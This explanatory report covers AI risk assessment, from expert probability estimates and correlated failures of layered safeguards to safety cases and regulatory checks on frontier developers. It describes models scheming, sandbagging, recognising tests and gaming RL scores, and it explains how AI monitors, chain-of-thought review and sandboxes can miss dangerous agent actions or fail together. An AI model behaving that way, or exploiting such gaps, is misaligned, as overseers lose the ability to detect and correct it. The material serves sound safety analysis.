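1. They choose one aspect of the system from a list that covers its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect.
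2. They ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from things the system does well as well as from its mistakes.
3. They write a scenario as a chain of events, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm.
4. They rate the harm on a six-level scale from marginal to globally catastrophic.
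5. They estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and place the whole scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The lowest band is for anything less likely than one in a trillion.
6. The spreadsheet combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card.

Suppose assessors put the probability that a model has a dangerous capability at 0.3, the probability that someone then misuses it at 0.01, and the probability that the misuse causes the harm at 0.1. The product is about one in 3,300. If each estimate is three times too low, the true figure is 27 times as high, or about one in 120.

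The multiplication is the same as in the diesel generator example, but the evidence for the inputs is weaker. Assessors may have measured one step, for example by finding that a red team got past a filter in 30% of its attempts, but they usually have to guess how many people would try and how many of those would succeed.

The spreadsheet's report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that minor scenarios do not dilute a severe one. But ten separate scenarios that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening add up to a nearly one-in-100 chance that at least one will happen. A reader who looks only at the highest level will miss this, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each level.

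Experts in other high-risk fields reviewed the method, but the spreadsheet was still an alpha version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They acknowledge that estimates for events that have never happened are hard to validate, and that two teams may reach different results. They see the main benefit as forcing assessors to write down their assumptions so that others can dispute them. This seems right, and it is also a reason not to treat a risk level of 4 as a measurement.

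Much of the assessment relies on expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate probabilities from their judgement and the available test results. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the Delphi technique. The experts make independent estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and then revise.

Experts often still disagree after discussing their estimates, and the rule for combining those estimates can matter more than any single expert's opinion. If one expert says one in 100 and another says one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 200 and the geometric mean is one in 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest estimate that remains after discussion. This is cautious, but one very worried expert can determine the result.

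Researchers can check experts' forecasts of common events by counting how often they are right, but a good record on common events is little evidence that experts can tell a one-in-10,000 event from a one-in-a-million event. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people find this distinction hard to make. Relying on expert elicitation alone is also risky because some experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

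### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Experts can estimate the probability of a harm only if someone has thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more possible harms. One team writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The teams repeat the process so that people imagine more of these events before they happen, and decision-makers receive a summary of the results.

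The underwriters' estimates go into a model that insurers already use for other disasters. In the model, events occur at random and cause losses of varying size. In the simplest case, an event that happens once in 1,000 years on average and costs $50 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues cite American terrorism insurance as a precedent. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, including property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. This shows that companies can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. However, the programme specified the bomb, the street corner and the wind, and did not ask insurers how likely such an attack was, which is the harder question for AI.

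The case for the proposal is mainly mathematical. Under certain assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues show that the process gives better risk estimates than looking only at past events. They also find that keeping the writers and underwriters independent helps, presumably because people who spend weeks writing a scenario may start to find it likely. A mathematical model cannot show that real underwriters would give accurate probabilities for AI disasters. Insurers normally learn from claims, and there are no claims for the worst scenarios.

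### Are developers too confident, or their critics too alarmed?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies should publish numbers anyway. The views are their own, but they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Joe Rogero is also an author of the AI risk assessment method described above.

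Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the five stated how much risk would be acceptable after all safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating that risk. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer should assume it has missed something important and include unknown dangers in its estimate of total risk.

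Their best example is a contradiction in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. A poorly understood danger may be small, but poor understanding is not evidence that it is.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten their frameworks, so some of these criticisms are out of date, but the complaint about numbers still applies to both.

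Collman and colleagues expect companies to reply that people would dispute any number they published. They answer that dispute is the purpose of publishing it, and that sound engineering requires a number even if it is a guess. This is a good argument for making the reasoning public, but a less convincing one for using the number to decide whether a model is safe, because a guess about unknown dangers could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and no available test would reveal the error. They also say that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and that it should not take a formal risk assessment to see this. Someone who doubts that claim could reasonably ask them for the same calculation they ask of companies.

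Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the opposite complaint, that people give severe scenarios too much weight without showing that they are likely. When a calculation includes extinction, almost any measure to prevent it seems justified. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected toll of eight. A government might spend very different amounts to prevent each, but nobody can tell from test results which probability is closer to the truth.

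The article takes its model for handling such a claim from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The physicists were right to investigate, and they could settle the question because they had a theory of the reactions involved. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a language model will do, so the same approach may leave them with a wide range of probabilities that they cannot narrow.

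Homeland Security Newswire is more persuasive when it recommends examining capability, likelihood and consequences separately. It cites a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Researchers can test part of that claim now by measuring whether agents can break into computers on a closed network and spread between them, but they cannot measure how likely someone is to release such a swarm or how likely one is to escape. If the agents can already spread, a developer would have good reason to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for estimates of likelihood and consequences.

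## Do layered safeguards fail together?

Adding a safeguard reduces risk less if it fails in the same situations as the existing ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out the two extremes. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each fails 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same situations, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

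### The beta-factor model

Real systems fall between these extremes. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once from one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel in a plant's diesel generators. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC.

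In the earlier nuclear example, each of two generators failed on demand with probability 0.02. If beta is 0.1, each generator fails from the shared cause with probability 0.002 and on its own with probability 0.018. The probability that both fail is then about:

0.002 + 0.018² ≈ 0.0023

This is nearly six times the 0.0004 that independence would give. The plant would lose all power about once in 14,000 years instead of once in 83,000. Buying more generators hardly helps:

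| Generators | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if beta is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.0020 |

With two generators, halving the shared failures cuts the probability that both fail by 43%, while halving the independent failures cuts it by only about 10%.

Engineers estimate beta from real events. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants, and staff classify each event before using it in risk calculations. The laboratory sorts diesel generator events by cause and by coupling factor, which is whatever allowed the cause to reach several generators, such as a common design or the same maintenance crew. Engineers can use the coupling factor to help decide what to change. Nuclear plant analysts mostly use models that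 are more detailed than the beta factor and allow for a shared cause that disables only some of the group.

### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

AI developers have no comparable record of failures, so Dung and Mai compared safeguards on paper. They took seven methods of aligning a model and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- **Cost.** Developers will not accept the method's expense or the loss of performance.
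- **Capability.** Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception.** A model pretends to be aligned from early in its training.
- **Collusion.** Several AI systems work together against the method.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.
- **Checking.** Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- **Generalisation.** A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

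Their summary table gives these results:

| Method | How it should work | Conditions in which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the good ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
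| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

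The first three methods are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. The methods that differ most from these three are expensive, and nobody has used Scientist AI or iterated amplification to build a leading model.

Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions to one that fails less often. Suppose a company's existing method fails 10% of the time. If the company adds a second method that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first fails, both fail together 5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together only 2% of the time.

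The analysis is theoretical, and its table and text are inconsistent in places. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in the table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also count sudden or extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception, but their table adds generalisation. This matters because they recommend combining it with debate, which they also mark as vulnerable to generalisation. The entries for the three methods that need few resources are consistent, so the warning about them stands, but the case for some of the alternatives is weaker than the table suggests.

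Two methods can share a weakness and still fail at different times, so the table cannot be used to estimate beta. The table also omits monitoring and safety evaluations, even though developers rely on both to catch problems that alignment methods miss.

### How often AI judges miss the same thing

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures directly, for safeguards that check an AI agent's action before it runs. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on the same 1,119 test actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block, and counted how often two safeguards missed the same one:

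| Pair | Misses separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. In the generator example, when the first generator has failed, the second fails only about 12% of the time.

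Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers, n. Two judges that each miss 10.5% together miss 5.2%. Solving 0.105ⁿ = 0.052 gives n ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together provide about two layers.

Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek were together equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, depending on whether Yang counted a referral to a human as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, so its apparent accuracy depended largely on a human reviewer who was not part of the study.

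A safeguard's own accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but the judges were already catching every additional action that these rules caught. Independence is not enough either, because the original rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set they were not designed for.

These results support combining different kinds of safeguard, but they do not justify confidence in multiplying miss rates to estimate how often all the safeguards would fail together. Yang found no sign that the rules and judges failed together, but a planned test of independence was inconclusive, partly because joint misses were too few. On another team's test set, where every safeguard missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was roughly midway between the level expected under independence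 and complete overlap. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, whereas a determined attacker would look for actions that all of them miss.

### Hard cases and shared causes

Safeguards can fail together without any shared defect, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each filter misses 5.9% of cases overall. About 2.5% of cases get past both filters, nearly all of them hard, even if the filters' errors on any particular case are unrelated. That is about seven times the 0.35% expected if their misses were independent overall.

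Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on the calculation method. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) similarly found that seven layered safeguards on small models did not fail independently, but could not attribute this to how the safeguards work. If two judges share a defect, replacing one may help, but a case that is hard for every language model needs a different kind of check.

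In deployed systems, the most obvious reason safeguards might fail together is that their filters are built from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, lists what two models may have in common: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, a vendor, and the tools and instructions around them. Buying a filter from another company removes only some of these, because companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, filters built from more capable models may be more likely to fail together.

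Monitoring can depend on the model it is supposed to check. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan. This can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, but if faulty training makes the reasoning misleading, alignment and monitoring can fail together. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

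OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but says that its reasoning is less monitorable. The model may still be safer on balance, but OpenAI has less independent evidence to reveal any error in its alignment assessment. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry more about other companies, which they fear will copy and extend Astra's architecture, the looped Transformer, until people cannot read models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

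A monitor that records an agent's commands, files and network traffic does not rely on the agent's honesty. But it can still fail together with the sandbox, because both may depend on the same computing environment. If an engineer marks a test environment as isolated when it has a live connection, the sandbox will not contain the agent, the monitor may treat outside traffic as simulated, and staff may underestimate the urgency of an alert. One wrong setting can therefore defeat all three safeguards, just as one tsunami flooded most of the generators at Fukushima.

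### Removing the hazard

The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), on AI guardrails, questions whether the popular idea of a guardrail is too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific strategies. One of these is the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safeguards by how much they depend on something working correctly at the moment of danger. The examples here are illustrative:

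| Rank | Control | Compressed-air tank | AI agent that helps with a company's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard | Use electric tools instead | Give the agent no access to the bank account |
| 2 | Substitute something less dangerous | Use a lower pressure | Let the agent draft payments but not send them |
| 3 | Add engineered protection | Fit a relief valve | Block payments above a fixed limit |
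| 4 | Set rules and train people | Teach workers to check the gauge | Require staff to review unusual payments |
| 5 | Protect whoever is exposed | Provide helmets | Keep most of the money in another account |

Removing a hazard ranks above filtering it because a filter has to recognise every dangerous case. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, even if its training, filter and monitor all fail.

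Layers of protection are for the hazards that remain. Engineers multiply the layers' failure probabilities, as in an event tree, and count a layer separately only if it doesn't depend on the other layers or on whatever started the event. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year and two filters each miss 10%. If the filters are independent, one action gets through each year. If the second filter misses half of what the first misses, as Yang's judges did, five get through. If the company removes the access that 90 of those actions need, both figures fall by a factor of ten, so it gets that reduction without having to know whether the filters are independent.

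Removing hazards is harder for developers of general-purpose models, because they cannot take out all the chemistry a poisoner might use without also taking out much of what a chemistry student needs. Dung and Mai's cost condition applies here too, since a company may leave a hazard in place if removing it would make its product less useful than a competitor's.

### Making the layers more independent

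A developer that has to rely on several layers can make them work in different ways. Ghanem recommends using checks without a learned model, such as a program that tests code for memory errors, wherever such checks exist. These checks do not share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only the faults their designers anticipated. Mixing models from different developers helps less. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

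Human reviewers can lose their independence as well. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may adopt it, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing it. Developers can also keep the monitor and the shutdown system on separate computers, with separate permissions and different staff, so one mistake is less likely to disable both.

To measure independence, a developer can run every layer on the same cases and divide the number that all of them miss by the number expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind for AI systems that write and check software. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the layers fail together more often than independent layers would. Yang's figures give a ratio of nearly 5 for the two judges and about 0.9 for the rules and the judge. These results apply only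 to those safeguards and those kinds of cases, so a developer would have to repeat the test whenever a model changed, and it might not notice the change. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches meant for one judge with an older model, and 36 of those substitutions showed up only in a record of which model had replied.

Developers could also pool reports of real failures and classify them by cause and coupling factor, as nuclear engineers do. But very low joint miss rates would still be hard to confirm, because the rule of three applies to a set of layers as it does to a single model.

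## Can a developer make a convincing safety case, and who checks it?

A safety case explains why a developer's test results, safeguards and limits on use are together enough to justify releasing a model. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Habli and colleagues describe this as part of a change in which regulators set goals and companies had to argue that they met them, because fixed rules can lag behind a changing technology. The offshore oil and rail industries also adopted safety cases after disasters.

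The same flexibility makes safety cases attractive for AI. But it also means that the assessment relies more on the judgment of whoever reads the case, because they have no detailed rulebook to compare it with.

### The parts of a safety case

The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, and the context is the use and setting in which the claim should hold. The evidence includes test results, logs and design records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

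Safety cases often leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. For example, a developer might claim that a filter is good enough because it blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The argument has to explain why those requests resemble the ones attackers will send and why ten misses are tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, which links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

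Here is a short safety case for an imaginary coding agent. Its four supporting claims are ones Apollo Research plans to test at OpenAI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rest is illustrative.

- **Claim:** Employees can use the agent for three months without it causing serious harm by secretly working against the company.
- **Context:** The company will use one fixed version of the model, in a sandbox with no internet access. Serious harm means theft of the model or damage to anyone outside the company.
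- **Argument:** Such harm requires the agent to attempt subversion and the company to miss the attempt. The first three supporting claims make an attempt unlikely, and the fourth makes it likely that the company would notice one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Engineers reviewed the tasks and the scoring | The scoring rewarded cheating that nobody noticed |
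| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Red-teamers tried for 1,000 hours | The model recognised the tests |
| The agent has not attempted subversion in use | Monitors flagged nothing in 30,000 sessions | The monitors missed attempts |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | They caught 60% of the attempts that testers planted | Real attempts are harder to read than planted ones |

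The 30,000 clean sessions, which look like the strongest evidence, are weaker if the monitors miss attempts. If the monitors caught every attempt, the rule of three would put the rate of attempts below one in 10,000 sessions. If they catch only 60%, the clean sessions count as 18,000, and the upper bound rises to one in 6,000. At that rate, the next 30,000 sessions would include about five attempts, and the monitors would miss about two of them.

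The company therefore needs another argument that a missed attempt would not do serious harm, perhaps because the sandbox would contain it. Writing out the case exposes this gap, which someone who saw only the four results might overlook.

### Incapable, controlled or trustworthy

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible explanations into types in another 2024 paper, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have since built on that work.

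The simplest argument for safety is that the model cannot do the harm. A model that cannot write working attack code cannot carry out a cyberattack, however badly it behaves. To support this argument, the developer needs to test the model with good tools and enough time to bring out its full ability, and to leave a margin for improvements that users may add later. The argument fails once the model is capable enough to do the harm. OpenAI rates the cyber capability of its Astra model Critical, so it can no longer use this argument for cyberattacks by Astra. The argument can also fail earlier if a model deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

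A developer with a capable model can argue instead that its safeguards would stop the harm. This argument needs evidence from people who have seriously tried to defeat those safeguards. For an agent, testers can assume that the model is hostile and check whether the monitors and the sandbox still work. The testers must be at least as good at attacking as the real adversary, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. The argument also fails if one weakness defeats several safeguards.

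The remaining option is to argue that the model could cause the harm but would not. The evidence might include training records, the model's behaviour in tests and measurements of its internal activity. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut the rate at which models schemed, or covertly worked against their developers, from over 10% to under 1%. But the rate may be higher when models do not realise they are being tested.

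Clymer and colleagues also consider deferring to AI advisers, but a developer would first have to make a case that the advisers are trustworthy.

As models become more capable, developers therefore have to move from arguments they can test fairly directly to arguments about what a model would do when nobody is testing it. These are harder to test, so the evidence is likely to be weakest for the models that could do the most harm.

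### What developers have written so far

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, 2026, after its summer of security incidents. The company says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so it can learn to cheat if cheating scores well. Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power remain an aspiration for OpenAI.

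The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

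OpenAI also wants several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

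These controls are useful, but a developer could adopt all of them without showing how much risk remains. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says the full list would be a large improvement but not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that it relies on enumerating risks. He would also count an attempt by a model as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because the attempt is evidence against the claim that the model can be trusted.

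The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes but does not appear to have published any.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the closest public equivalent. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

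Anthropic supports that last judgement with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It draws weaker conclusions from each of these alone, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not share the same errors. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both the alignment assessment and the lessons from earlier models.

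In the report, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from broad misalignment it had not noticed. Its safety case therefore depends mainly on the absence of such misalignment. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is hard to establish without a complete list of failure modes.

### The danger of safety on paper

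A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that caused the fire. His 2009 report warned against "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer.

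Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and discount the rest. She wanted safety engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

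AI developers have strong reasons to want to find their models safe, since a competitor may release its own within weeks. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* also quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is one former employee, but he was unusually well placed to see how safety reports are produced.

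OpenAI's guidelines offer a partial remedy by calling for dissents, in which people set out before a run how it might go wrong. Another proposal is to write a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. An opposing argument could still be useful for AI, particularly when the developer would otherwise write the only argument.

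### What established practice would add

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most work on AI safety cases borrows the name from established industries but leaves out much of the method. Researchers often decide whether a finished model is safe to deploy by testing it for dangerous behaviour. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They also keep updating the safety case until the aircraft is retired.

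Their example starts with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, then covers two hazardous events. One is that the model has capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer must present controls and evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment.

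In the weapons example, the analysis starts with the training data, from which the model learns dangerous information. There is too much data to remove all of that information, so the developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards. The owner may also have to accept side effects, such as human feedback making the model flatter users more.

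This is better than a list of test scores because it records why the developer needed each safeguard and who accepted the remaining risk. But it also shows how much established practice leaves unsolved. The evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular model. Human feedback and deliberative alignment both train the same model, so they may fail on the same requests. The top claim doesn't specify how often harm would be acceptable.

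British safety law deals with that last problem through the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this helps when the possible harm is so severe that even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. But it may not help much, because almost no cost looks disproportionate to preventing human extinction, and the company still needs some estimate of the probability to know where to stop.

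Habli, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues at York propose a more complete structure in the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It combines four arguments:

- **Ethics:** whether the use is acceptable when people weigh safety against privacy, fairness and other values.
- **The whole system:** whether the equipment, procedures and people around the AI control its hazards.
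- **A model with one purpose:** whether its data and tests suit that purpose.
- **A general-purpose model:** whether evaluations, audits and red-teaming show that safeguards control its dangerous capabilities.

Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify the danger that it will needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers then penalise that recommendation during training. The clinical claim and the technical claim support each other, and a reviewer can trace the connection.

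This is a good answer to the complaint that AI researchers look only at the model. It works best for a hospital, which knows its patients and procedures. The developer of a public chatbot knows much less about the systems around its model, so it has to rely heavily on the fourth argument. Habli and colleagues say researchers have so far produced only preliminary templates and examples for that argument.

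### Who can stop a release?

Nuclear and aviation regulators can prevent a plant or aircraft from legally operating by refusing approval. No regulator in the United States or the European Union has the same general power to approve frontier AI models before release.

The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and withdrawing one from the European market would not stop people from using it elsewhere.

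American states have focused more on transparency and audits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Illinois has passed an audit law. An audit can expose a weak safety case, but it stops a release only if the law also lets someone act on the findings.

California legislators have considered two bills on who should check AI models. As debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, giving their developers some legal protection, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. Neither bill would by itself have required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

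Courts could stop a developer, though usually only after someone sues. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has also sued OpenAI. A judge would have to decide whether the law supports an order to halt development, which is a slower and less predictable check than a licence.

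| Check | What it provides | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or aviation licensing | Review before operation | Yes |
| European Commission | Documents, evaluations and fines | It can seek restriction or withdrawal, but does not give prior approval |
| State audit law | An outside examination | Only if the law gives someone that power |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as debated in 2025 | Voluntary certification and standards for auditors | No |
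| Courts | A ruling on a particular dispute | Yes, if a judge grants an order |
| White House accord | A promise to use outside auditors | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Inside access and published findings | No |

The accord in the table is a voluntary agreement that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September 2026. Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police" in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Companies can also decline voluntary checks. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute that month.

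### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for a time. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them in September 2026, but have given them different access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, including having no equity in the company. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

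OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on the claims about subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

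Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Her objection matters because an employee may know about a problem that nobody thought to include in the files.

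METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of an external review can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company checked their draft.

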